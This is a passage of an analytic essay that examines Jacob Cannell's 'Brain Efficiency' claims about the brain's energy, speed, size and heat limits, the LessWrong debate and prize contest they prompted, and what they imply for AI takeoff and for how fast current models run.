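# Jacob Cannell's claims about the brain's speed, size, circuits and learning in "Brain Efficiency" (2022)

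## The 2022 post and what it set out to show

*Brain Efficiency* is a long essay by Jacob Cannell on how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of computing. He published it in January 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Cannell runs vast.ai, a startup that operates a market for computing power, and he came to the subject through neuroscience and programming graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. He concluded that the brain is already near the best that ordinary computing hardware could do with the same power, and that AI therefore has little room for a sudden leap once it matches people.

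"Efficiency" covers several different things in *Brain Efficiency*, and Cannell takes them one at a time:

- energy: operations per joule
- space: operations per square or cubic millimetre
- speed: the delay in carrying out important learned tasks
- circuits: how large a circuit, and how many steps, a basic task needs
- data: how many observations a learner needs to reach a given level of circuit efficiency

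He also lists software, meaning how well learned methods suit important tasks, but sets it aside. This includes the procedures people use to discover new physics or design learning algorithms, which he grants culture is still improving rapidly. He also limits his claims to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. For multiplying large numbers, he thinks the case that brains are inefficient is "quite strong". These exclusions cover much of what people want AI for, including scientific research.

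### The takeoff argument

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days, weeks or at most months.

Cannell starts from the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), explicit or implicit, as parity with the brain. What happens after AGI arrives then depends on how much further machines can improve. If the brain is six orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of a million, short of the practical limit on energy efficiency, hardware could still become about a million times more efficient after AI had caught up. Cannell reckons this would take perhaps two decades at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors per chip, but an AI improving its own hardware might do it much faster, which would be a hard takeoff. If the brain is instead close to the limit, engineers must use up most of the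 possible improvement just to reach parity, so little remains afterwards and takeoff is slower.

The figure of six orders of magnitude matches an estimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for over a decade that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell quotes him as saying the brain is "something like half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. Cannell thinks this estimate is badly wrong, and he uses the brain's efficiency as one of his main arguments against Yudkowsky's scenario.

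He draws other predictions from the same premise. If brains are efficient, AGI will become feasible only near the end of Moore's law. If they are extremely efficient, AGI will have to resemble the brain in its hardware and in how much data it needs, and will even need something like an upbringing.

Readers disputed the logic of this as well as the physics. Vaniver pointed out in a comment on *Brain Efficiency* that efficiency is a ratio and that the denominator can change. Birds fly very far per calorie, but a jet burning cheap fuel gets from New York to London faster, and nobody had to match the bird's efficiency first. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, doubted that better chips would drive a fast takeoff. In his model, people first get brain-like ability by running inefficient algorithms on many GPUs. Ability then rises through better code, more training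 or more hardware, all of which seem quicker than fabricating a new generation of chips.

Cannell accepted part of this. He replied that algorithmic knowledge was already the bottleneck, since anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs. The same machines, he said, would run about 1,000 copies of it at roughly a kilowatt each, which comes to about $2,000 a year per copy for power and cooling. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that this was very little for an AGI, and Cannell agreed that energy was probably not a tight constraint on the cost of early systems. He still made the weaker claim that the world's power supply and chip factories limit how many such systems can exist soon.

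The 2022 argument is mainly about whether better hardware could cause a fast takeoff. It applies much less to better code, because Cannell set most of that question aside at the start.

### The exact claim

Cannell's final statement is narrower than the takeoff argument might suggest. Cannell writes that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be" if the machine meets three conditions. It runs on 10 watts. It must shed that heat at about 1 kilowatt per square metre of surface, which sets its radius at about 10 centimetres. It learns from about 10 billion steps of experience, or roughly five a second for 64 years.

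The word "conventional" is important because it excludes reversible computers (which avoid erasing information and could in principle recover most of the energy that ordinary machines waste) and quantum computers. Cannell grants that such machines could do much better on energy, but he expects them at brain scale only after AGI has arrived on ordinary hardware. He has not always kept the qualifier. When the pseudonymous LessWrong author DaemonicSigil attacked the broader wording in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation". A commenter then argued that his case against Yudkowsky needs the broader version. Cannell disagreed, comparing his task to showing that one particular bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere, which does not require showing that no future technology ever could. That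 is a fair answer to a scenario in which an AI rewrites itself on today's GPUs, but it does not cover an AI that spends a few years inventing new hardware.

### Terms the argument uses

A synapse is a junction between two neurons. Cannell treats it as a stored number (a weight) and a multiplier in one device. If a signal of strength 2 arrives at a synapse of weight 0.5, the receiving neuron gets 1. He counts each use of a synapse, called a synaptic operation, as one to ten low-precision multiply-adds. With about 200 trillion synapses, each active once every two seconds on average, the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> multiply-adds per second. Cannell estimates that a single GPU from 2021 could match that rate.

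Clock rate is the number of basic steps a device takes per second. A GPU takes about a billion steps per second and a neuron takes at most about a thousand, so a GPU takes about a million steps between two spikes of the fastest neuron.

Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that each depend on the one before. It is easy to confuse with throughput, which is how much work the system completes in a given time. A thousand clerks, each adding one column of figures, finish a thousand columns in the time one clerk needs for one, so their throughput is high. But if each column begins with the total of the previous one, the thousand clerks take as long as one clerk working alone, and only a faster clerk would shorten the time.

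Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. A processor that reads a trillion bytes per second can read a network of 100 billion bytes at most ten times a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

A von Neumann machine, such as a GPU, keeps its memory separate from its processor, so it has to fetch each weight before multiplying by it. A neuromorphic machine, also called processor-in-memory, multiplies where the weight is stored, as a synapse does, so only the neuron's output has to travel. Because the brain has roughly 10,000 weights for every neuron, Cannell estimates that this reduces data movement about 10,000-fold. He estimates that a GPU-like machine with its memory 3 centimetres away would use almost 3 kilojoules to read a brain's worth of weights once. Reading them a hundred times per second would take about 300 kilowatts, compared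 with 10 watts for the brain.

### The energy premise

That last estimate, like several later ones, depends on an assumption about the energy needed to move information. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. Cannell noted that a switch working with so little energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about once in a hundred, and he took about 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable bit. He then applied this figure to wires. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumed that a bit uses the full 1 eV for each tile it crosses. The result is about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>-13</sup> joules) per bit per millimetre, or about 10 with low voltages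 and elaborate error correction. Wires in real chips use close to this amount. Applied to all the wiring in a brain, the same rule gives about 1 watt, and Cannell concluded that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the energy limit for its size. He exempted light and superconductors, which lose far less energy over distance, but considered them too bulky or impractical for the short connections inside a chip.

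### The 2023 prize contest

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired the analysis but could not judge the physics himself, announced *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He promised to reward entries that moved the technical debate forward, whichever side they took. Cannell supplied a summary of his claims:

1. Computers consist of components that are themselves simpler computers, down to elements a few nanometres across. Further shrinking is impossible in practice.
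2. At that scale heat produces noise, and reliable computing at speed takes a substantial multiple of the Landauer energy.
3. A wire is a chain of such elements that only pass their input along. Reversible wires exist, but they cost so much in size or speed that neither brains nor chips use them.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory, with heavy penalties in size, speed and sensitivity to noise.
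5. The brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers, meaning that a designer could hardly improve one of its qualities without giving up some of another.
6. Computers are approaching the same frontier from a different region of design, and shrinkage is nearing its end.

Cannell added the last two claims after a commenter complained that the original four did not mention the brain. The same commenter largely accepted the physical claims but said they were nowhere near enough to rule out a fast takeoff. Cannell replied that nobody could prove or disprove a fast takeoff beyond doubt, but he thought the claims weakened Yudkowsky's case by counting against large gains from nanotechnology. He thought they also made large software gains less likely, because evolution had tuned the brain's learning algorithms over the same period as its hardware.

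Yudkowsky also joined the thread and asked how a synapse that uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules per signal could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does far more than flip a bit, because it reads a weight, multiplies by it at low precision and then updates it. Yudkowsky did not think this explained the 10,000 molecules.

In July Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Steven Byrnes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Cannell put up part of the prize money. Erdil had suggested looking for a real cable that beats the proposed bound, and another participant, spxtr, calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose as little as 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure of 10.

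Byrnes gave the fullest account of what is wrong with Cannell's tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argues that moving a bit, unlike erasing one, requires no minimum energy. A chip wire loses energy because it acts as a capacitor that the chip must charge and discharge, and this loss grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire would be distinguishable from noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, so wires run at about three orders of magnitude more voltage than they need and lose about six orders of magnitude more energy. All of that excess could be saved in principle, but Byrnes doesn't expect this to happen soon. The alternatives, such as tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches, have reached laboratory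 demonstrations at most. His own estimate for conventional chips is also close to Cannell's, which he attributes partly to dimensional analysis and otherwise to coincidence. A commenter on his post checked the engineering papers from which Cannell took the tile model and found that they use it for switches packed as densely as possible, and use the capacitor formula for long wires.

DaemonicSigil's entry, *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), disputes that even erasing a bit requires 1 eV, arguing that a careful procedure can recover most of the energy that holds the bit in place. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whom Cannell cites for the 1 eV figure, later explained in a comment there that he had been describing conventional designs, which discard the whole signal energy. He said that one can in theory use somewhat less energy, though this generally takes longer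 and the control machinery may itself use a substantial amount.

Gietelink Oldenziel had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's views to give a talk on them. By the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He was judging as a layman, but Byrnes's argument and the coaxial cable example both support his doubts about the model as a general law of wires. Cannell regretted the word "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off among size, speed and energy for dense, dissipative wiring. In later comments he maintains that the critics refuted only a tangent about coaxial cable, and that nanoscale wires in both brains and chips still use close to 1 eV per nanometre. That figure is roughly right for existing hardware and agrees with Byrnes's estimate.

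### What the later claims need from the wire model

Cannell's explanation that the brain is slow to save energy assumes that each operation needs some minimum energy, since a brain that used a thousandth of the energy per operation could run a thousand times faster on the same 10 watts. The measured energy per operation is enough to explain why today's brains and chips must trade speed against energy. Only the stronger claim, that no conventional design could escape this trade-off, needs the tile model or a replacement for it. Cannell's forecast for the end of Moore's law can likewise stand without the model as a prediction about what chipmakers will achieve, and Byrnes's pessimism about the alternatives supports that prediction.

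The cooling argument is based on the brain's surface area and takes its 10-watt power consumption as given. The shortage of memory and bandwidth on GPUs follows from their specifications. The claims about circuit depth and data efficiency are based on counts of steps and observations, so they don't depend on how much energy wires use.

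## Speed: why the brain is slow, and whether machines can think faster

A chip's clock rate is about a million times the brain's, and its signals travel faster by about the same factor. The fastest axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at about 100 metres per second, while electrical signals travel at about half the speed of light. A signal therefore covers roughly 10 centimetres per clock step in either machine, and in *Brain Efficiency* Cannell infers that both are proportioned so that a signal can cross their width in one step. He attributes the brain's slow clock rate to energy.

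### Clock rate and power

Cannell first rules out low voltage as the explanation. In CMOS, the standard transistor technology, the highest possible clock rate *f* depends on the supply voltage *V* and the threshold voltage *V*<sub>t</sub> at which a transistor switches on:

*f* ∝ (*V* − *V*<sub>t</sub>)² / *V*

He uses 1.0 and 0.5 volts for a chip and 0.070 and 0.055 volts for a neuron.

- Chip: (1.0 − 0.5)² / 1.0 = 0.25
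- Neuron: (0.070 − 0.055)² / 0.070 ≈ 0.0032

The first result is about 78 times the second. A 1 GHz chip running at the brain's voltages would therefore slow to about 13 MHz, which is still about 13,000 times faster than a neuron.

The squared term is the textbook form, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Gate Delays, Power, and Scaling* (2009). In *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS* (1997), Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz used an exponent between 1 and 2, and expected 1.3 to 1.5 for the chips of their day. Those values give roughly 75 to 150 MHz, which helps Cannell's case. A bigger problem is that the simple formula ignores the current that leaks through a transistor below its threshold, which matters a lot at only 15 millivolts above threshold. Neurons also aren't transistors, since they switch by letting ions through channels. The 13 MHz figure is therefore very rough,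 but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 for voltage alone to explain the gap.

Power is a better explanation. The power a chip uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the capacitance it has to charge, so at a fixed voltage a tenfold increase in clock rate means a tenfold increase in power. Cannell applies this to a neuromorphic machine with as many synapses as the brain:

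| Clock rate | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 1 kHz (the brain) | 10 W |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW |
| 1 GHz | 10 MW |

The calculation assumes a minimum energy per operation and synapses that are active as rarely as those in the brain, where the average synapse is active in only about one step out of 2,000. If anything, it underestimates the energy use of fast machines, since a higher clock rate usually also requires a higher voltage.

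This is a good reason for an animal to have a slow brain, but a much weaker reason to expect slow machines. At Cannell's figure of $2,000 a year per kilowatt, the 10-kilowatt machine would cost about $20,000 a year to run and would do a thousand years of thinking in that year. On his figures, the cost of electricity would hardly matter if someone could build such a machine.

His other point is about memory. A machine's power budget limits how many bytes it can move per second. If it can move 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, it can read a memory of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes once a second, or a memory of 10<sup>5</sup> bytes a billion times a second. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for a learner, because a machine with a small memory forgets what it has learned and must use computation to relearn it. He estimates that a lifetime of experience comes to about 10<sup>15</sup> bits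 after compression. The brain's synapses, at about 5 bits each, hold about the same amount, which he considers "probably not a coincidence". He also notes that primates, whales and the elephant lineage separately evolved very large brains along with lifespans of 40 years or more, so evolution seems to have favored using energy for memory more than once.

### A thousand copies at brain speed

Cannell's main example of this trade-off in machines is a brain-sized network on GPUs from 2021. One such GPU could do about as much arithmetic per second as the brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. The network's 10<sup>15</sup> bits take up about 125 terabytes, while the Nvidia GPU with the most memory at the time held 80 gigabytes. The network therefore needs at least 1,000 GPUs just to fit, and together these can do enough arithmetic for about 1,000 brains. Cannell says the extra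 arithmetic can be used to run 1,000 copies at ordinary brain speed, but not to run one copy 1,000 times faster.

The reason is memory bandwidth. An 80-gigabyte GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second can read its whole memory only 25 times a second, so a network that uses every weight at each step can run at most 25 steps per second.

Running extra copies of a network adds little memory traffic because the copies can share each read. By Cannell's count, a GPU can do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one value from memory. A single copy of the network multiplies a grid of *N* × *N* weights by one list of *N* inputs, which takes about *N*² multiplications and as many fetches, so almost all of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused. With *N* copies, the GPU multiplies the same weights by *N* different lists, which takes *N*³ multiplications but only about 3*N*²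 memory operations. Engineers call this batching, and companies use it to serve many users from one model. It doesn't speed up a single copy, and it can add delay while the batch fills. Cannell mentions Tesla's self-driving cars as a system where that delay is a serious problem.

Cannell overstated his case when he told Daniel Kokotajlo that a million GPUs would give more copies and more distinct minds, but no increase in speed. Adding GPUs can make a single mind faster because bandwidth adds up across chips. With ten times as many GPUs, each holds a tenth of the weights and can read its share in a tenth of the time. This stops helping once the delays in passing results between chips and the fixed overhead of each operation take up most of the time, so the disagreement should be about where that point is.

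Cannell draws a weak and a strong conclusion about speed. The weak one, in *Brain Efficiency*, is that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. This is close to true by definition, because with the hardware and clock rate fixed, a mind can only be faster by using fewer steps, and Cannell thinks the brain already uses nearly the minimum. It does not rule out an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, since an artificial brain on the same chips might be that fast too.

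Cannell makes the strong version of the claim in his comments, where he told Kokotajlo that for a brain-sized model on GPUs a "1000x speedup just isn't possible in any near future time frame". He expected neuromorphic hardware to allow large speedups eventually, probably after the first AGI. He also argued that for training it hardly matters whether one model runs faster or many copies run in parallel, because 1,000 copies learning for a month get through about 83 years of experience. That seems right for learning from many separate experiences, but much less so for a long proof or a chain of experiments, where each step depends on the result of the last.

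In 2023 Cannell seemed to say the opposite, in reply to a commenter who had suggested that an AI might grow biological brains in vats. He wrote that these would take too long to train, since the "whole advantage" of silicon AI is that it thinks faster, though it uses an enormous amount of energy to do so. The two statements are compatible if he had in mind later hardware, or learning through many parallel copies. But if he thinks speed is the main advantage of silicon, he can't also offer the brain's slowness as a general reason not to worry about AI.

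### The energy-budget objection

Most of Cannell's critics accepted his trade-off but questioned why a machine should be limited to 10 watts. Vaniver pointed out that brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas he could run 200 watts through his GPU and release the heat into his room for almost nothing. Kokotajlo applied the same argument to speed. He said that, at best, Cannell had shown that the brain is about as fast as its tiny energy budget allows, and computers have much larger budgets. He also thought that energy was less than 10% of the cost of computing, so chip designers could sacrifice energy efficiency for speed.

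Cannell answered that GPUs have a "faster clock speed but not faster thought speed", because they use up their speed simulating a large circuit with too little memory. This is a reasonable answer about GPUs, but it moves the argument from energy to memory bandwidth. The two had similar views on energy. Both thought an AI needing a billion times the brain's energy would be impractical, but one needing a thousand times as much would not be.

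DirectedEvolution, another LessWrong commenter, noted that Cannell's conclusion depends heavily on the words "equivalent hardware". He wanted Cannell to explain why developers couldn't overcome any inefficiency by spending more on chips and power, and why energy and size were the right measures. Cannell's best answer is that power limits the number of AGIs that can run. In 2023 he calculated that if each AGI used 20 kilowatts, the world's entire power output of about 5 terawatts would support only 250 million. He granted in the same comment that chip production was by far the nearer bottleneck. Neither limit prevents a small number of very fast systems, which is the case that matters most for a sudden takeoff.

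Max H, a pseudonymous commenter, argued from power density that the brain is "massively underclocked". A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, which he converted to 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre by assuming a thickness of 1 millimetre. The brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Chip designers usually use extra power to raise the clock rate, so he expected that anyone who got the brain's computation working in silicon could soon run it orders of magnitude faster. A reply defended Cannell's view that a wide, slow memory is the most power-efficient design.

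These positions are closer than they look, because Cannell's table also allows a thousandfold speedup for a thousandfold increase in power. Max H's comparison leaves out how a processor uses its power. A GPU that uses most of its energy to fetch weights can have a very high power density and still run a large network slowly. His argument works for a machine that stores its weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, but nobody has built one at the scale of a brain.

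### The 10,000-fold claim

The same dispute reached a wider audience in 2025 through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They observe that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times. They argue that even if reproducing one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, modern hardware could still run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster. At a billion operations a second, it would reproduce a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's hundred.

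Some readers called this an egregious error, arguing mainly that a spike involves far more than 1,000 operations. A neuron has at least 1,000 synapses, each needing at least one multiplication, and a single 16-bit multiplier contains about 5,000 logic gates. The online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?* explains that the figure means 1,000 operations in series, with as many transistors as necessary working in parallel. On that reading the complaint fails, because a thousand multiplications done at once take no longer than one, and a floating-point multiplication takes around eight clock cycles, well within 1,000. One critic who had called the claim "utterly false" withdrew the objection after Max H explained this.

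Another commenter tried to test the claim on Nvidia's H100 GPU. He treated 7,000 fully connected neurons as a 7,000 × 7,000 matrix multiplication and estimated that each spike would take about a millisecond, or around a million clock cycles. But he had counted the work of multiplying two matrices, which is enough to run 7,000 copies of the network in a batch. One copy needs only 49 million multiplications, and reading its weights would take tens of microseconds. That is hundreds of times faster than a neuron spiking 100 times a second, though the network is smaller than an insect's brain.

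For a full-sized brain, the book's claim requires hard-wired circuits on a scale nobody has attempted. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated that giving each of the 175 billion weights in a GPT-3-sized model its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Someone replying scaled this up to 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, roughly brain scale, and got about 2 square kilometres of chip. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit a single shared clock to about 300 kHz. The engineer answered that designers would split the work across many separately clocked chips, but signals would still need time to travel between them.

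The 10,000-fold figure is defensible as a rough statement about what transistors could do in principle. But the words "modern hardware" are misleading, because most readers will think of the chips companies use for AI. Those chips can't run anything brain-sized at close to that speed.

### How fast models actually run

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gave the best-known estimate for real AI systems. On Nvidia's A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model at the time had around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and every multiplication had to wait for the previous one. So:

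100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

A token is a word or part of a word, and 20 milliseconds per token is 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people, and that total computation was a better measure than clock rate.

The estimate uses 100 microseconds per multiplication for economic reasons. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which is over 1,000 tokens per second, but most of the GPU would be idle. Chipmakers have since found a better way to reach such speeds, by keeping the weights in fast memory on the chip itself. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, discussed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running at 1,500 tokens per second on hardware from Cerebras,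 which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. By October 2026 the same size of model ran at 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second, according to *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026). Frontier models have sped up too. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times that of Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. Those ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8.

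| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical large model on A100 GPUs, 2024 | about 100 layers | 50 (estimate) | Erdil |
| Fable 5 | undisclosed | about 68 (implied) | Er |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | undisclosed | about 150 (implied) | Er |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | undisclosed | up to 750 | Er |
| Llama 3.3 on Cerebras | 70 billion | 2,100–2,500 | Hart |
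| Gemma 4 on Groq | 31 billion | up to 3,431 | Hart |

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second is therefore still fairly accurate for ordinary service, but much too low as a maximum. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) reports that people converse at about 100 to 300 words per minute. If 50 tokens make about 20 words, as in Erdil's conversion, GPT-5.6 Sol produces text at 60 to 180 times the speed of speech.

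Counting sequential steps gives a closer comparison with Cannell's claim. He estimates that a processing step in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, which is 100 steps per second. A model that does 200 sequential multiplications per token and runs at 750 tokens per second takes 150,000 steps per second, or 1,500 times as many. The real number may be several times lower, because a small model often drafts a few tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. Even so, the speedup is roughly near the thousandfold that Cannell thought was out of reach for GPUs.

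It doesn't refute him, since his claim was about brain-sized networks and the 70-billion-parameter Llama has about 1/3,000 as many weights as the brain has synapses. He had already said that GPUs are "amazing at simulating insect brains at high speeds". The pattern in the table also fits his diagnosis, because the fastest systems keep the weights closest to the arithmetic and the smaller of the two open models is faster. But how much his claim matters in practice now depends on whether capable AI needs a brain-sized network, and on whether such a network must use all its weights at every step. DeepSeek's V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

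Erdil had a good point that fast output isn't the same as fast thinking. Developers can often trade speed for quality, and a system that needs a long search to match a person may end up slower than the person. Deep Blue matched Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 only by running on a supercomputer, and consumer machines of the time would have needed far more time per move to reach that level. In 2024 Max H calculated that 50 tokens per second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, over 100 times what a developer writes, but he added that models then were good mostly for routine code. Another commenter proposed comparing how long people and language models take on the hardest tasks both can do, and estimated that the models were 10 to 100 times faster.

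That is the right kind of test, and it should measure elapsed time. An AI agent has to wait for software to compile, experiments to finish and people to answer. If such waiting takes up a tenth of a job that a person now does, even infinitely fast thought makes the job only ten times faster. To settle how much faster AI thinks in practice, researchers would need to give people and agents the same long tasks, require the same quality, and record thinking time separately from waiting time. To test Cannell's strong claim, they would need to run ever larger networks for a single user, adding chips as the network grows, and see whether the speed holds. If GPUs can still run 100,000 steps per second with around 10<sup>14</sup> weights in use at each step, he is wrong. He is probably right about GPUs of the A100's generation, because an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds per multiplication and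 each step can last only 10 microseconds.

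## Size, heat and the end of Moore's law

Cannell's energy claim depends on the brain's size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy, so he has to explain why a designer couldn't shrink it. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates how small a brain could be and then argues that a much smaller one would run too hot.

### How small a brain could be

About 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in 1,000 cubic centimetres average 5 cubic micrometres each, including their share of the wiring, blood vessels and supporting cells. Cannell compares this with the smallest volume a synapse could need.

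An analog device represents a number by how many charge carriers, such as ions or electrons, cross it. Heat makes some of them go astray, and the random error grows with the square root of their number *N*. The device can therefore distinguish only about √*N* levels:

precision in bits ≈ log<sub>2</sub> *N* − noise ≈ ½ log<sub>2</sub> *N*

The last step uses Cannell's error rate of 6% per carrier at the brain's 70 millivolts. Eight bits means 256 levels, so *N* is 256², or 65,536, which he rounds to 100,000. He allows a molecule of about one cubic nanometre for each carrier.

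He chose 8 bits because artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and because digital multipliers start to beat analog ones at about that precision. Measured synapses average about 5 bits. He also notes that real synapses pass roughly 100,000 ions per signal.

If a tenth of the synapses are this precise, they need about 2 cubic millimetres in total. Cannell's energy figures imply about a million kilometres of wiring, which adds at least 1 cubic millimetre even if it is only a nanometre thick. Together that makes 3 cubic millimetres, about 1/300,000 of the brain's volume, which corresponds to 1/70 of its width. Cannell concludes that the brain is at most about 100 times wider than necessary. He considers 10 times more likely, because fast long-distance wires must be much thicker and the calculation leaves out everything that keeps cells alive and cool.

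The upper figure hardly depends on the 8-bit assumption. At 5 bits a synapse needs only about 1,000 carriers, but the wires still take up 1 cubic millimetre, so the figure stays close to 100. The lower figure depends on a guess about wire thickness. Both figures are also based on a separate analog multiplier for every weight. A digital machine could keep each weight in eight memory cells and share one fast multiplier among thousands of weights, but it would then have to move the weights to the multiplier, as a GPU does.

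### The heat argument

An object that loses heat only by radiation settles at the temperature *T* where

power / area = σ*T*⁴

and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in SI units. Cannell divides 10 watts by 0.01 square metres to get 1,000 watts per square metre, about the intensity of sunlight on the ground. That gives 364 K, or 91 °C. He then shrinks the brain while keeping its power at 10 watts, because shorter wires save energy but synapses still need as much as before. A tenth of the width means a hundredth of the area, which raises the temperature 3.2 times. A hundredth of the width raises it 10 times.

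His area is too small. A sphere of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a radius of 6.2 centimetres and a surface of 0.048 square metres, nearly five times his figure. This changes the results considerably:

| Brain width | With Cannell's area | With a sphere's area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 1,000 W/m², 364 K | 210 W/m², 246 K |
| One tenth | 100,000 W/m², 1,150 K | 21,000 W/m², 780 K |
| One hundredth | 10 million W/m², 3,640 K | 2.1 million W/m², 2,460 K |

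An uncooled brain in empty space would settle at 246 K (−27 °C) and freeze. In a room at 20 °C, it would also absorb radiation from the walls and settle at about 51 °C, so a living brain needs only a little cooling. Cannell makes the same error in his final claim, where he derives a radius of 10 centimetres from 10 watts at 1 kilowatt per square metre. Those figures give a surface area of 0.01 square metres, and a sphere of that area has a radius of less than 3 centimetres.

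Commenters raised a more basic objection, that brains and chips lose little heat by radiation because moving fluid carries it away. Cannell replied that he used the formula only to indicate the temperature without active cooling, and that what matters is power per unit of surface area. Another commenter said that the computer and its radiator can differ in size, because a fluid can carry heat from a small machine to a large cooling surface. Cannell agreed that the two are "partially decoupled" in humans, who sweat over their whole skin, and thought this might make a tenfold difference.

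A third commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and warming from 0 to 100 °C, would remove about 400 megawatts. That is 40 million times the brain's heat output. Forcing water through fine pipes at that speed would take enormous pressure, but a much slower flow would still be more than enough to cool the brain. At 0.1 metres per second and 10 degrees of warming, water in the same pipes would remove about 42 kilowatts.

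Existing chips are better evidence, because they already shed heat at these densities. NVIDIA's A100, the data-centre GPU of Cannell's time, gives off about 480,000 watts per square metre of chip. Its successor Rubin, now in full production according to NVIDIA, gives off between 1.1 and 1.4 million. A brain a tenth as wide would give off far less heat per square metre than either chip, even using Cannell's figure for its area. A brain a hundredth as wide would give off somewhat more per square metre than Rubin.

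Heat therefore doesn't prevent engineers from building a 10-watt brain a tenth as wide as a human's. It may help explain why human brains didn't evolve to be that small, since an animal's food has to supply the energy to pump its coolant as well as to run its brain. For its size, brain tissue uses about ten times as much power as the rest of the body, and the human brain is about three times larger than expected for a primate.

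In the 2023 debate, Cannell said the link between temperature and size was not one of his core claims. But it matters for his energy claim, because he grants that a smaller brain with shorter wires could be up to a few orders of magnitude more efficient.

Fast processors have to stay flat so that heat can escape, which limits their connections to memory. If engineers make every feature *D* times smaller, they can fit *D*² times as many transistors on the chip, but at most *D* times as many wires leading off it.

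### The forecast for chips

Cannell thought that the features of a 2021 GPU could in principle shrink by another factor of 100, which would allow 10,000 times as many transistors. In practice he expected a factor of 10, and so 100 times as many transistors, with only about 3 times better energy efficiency. He took these limits from a model by the engineer Ralph Cavin and colleagues. Starting from a GPU with about 30 billion transistors that uses 300 watts:

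- 30 billion × 100 = 3 trillion transistors
- 300 watts × 100 / 3 = 10 kilowatts

Cannell thought 10 kilowatts was unrealistic for one GPU. He predicted "crazy cooling designs" or "dark silicon", meaning chips that must keep many of their transistors switched off.

In the comments he described the end of Moore's law as a series of barriers, each of which halts progress in another kind of machine. The first has already halted CPUs, which run a few streams of instructions quickly. For decades smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so clock rates could rise. That trend, called Dennard scaling, has ended, and extra transistors now do little for serial speed. Next, he expects energy per operation to stop improving, which will halt progress in GPUs and other von Neumann machines. He thinks neuromorphic machines can go further, but that switching to them is a one-time gain. Finally,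 components will reach their minimum size, and after that only reversible or quantum computers will be able to improve much.

### What chips have done since

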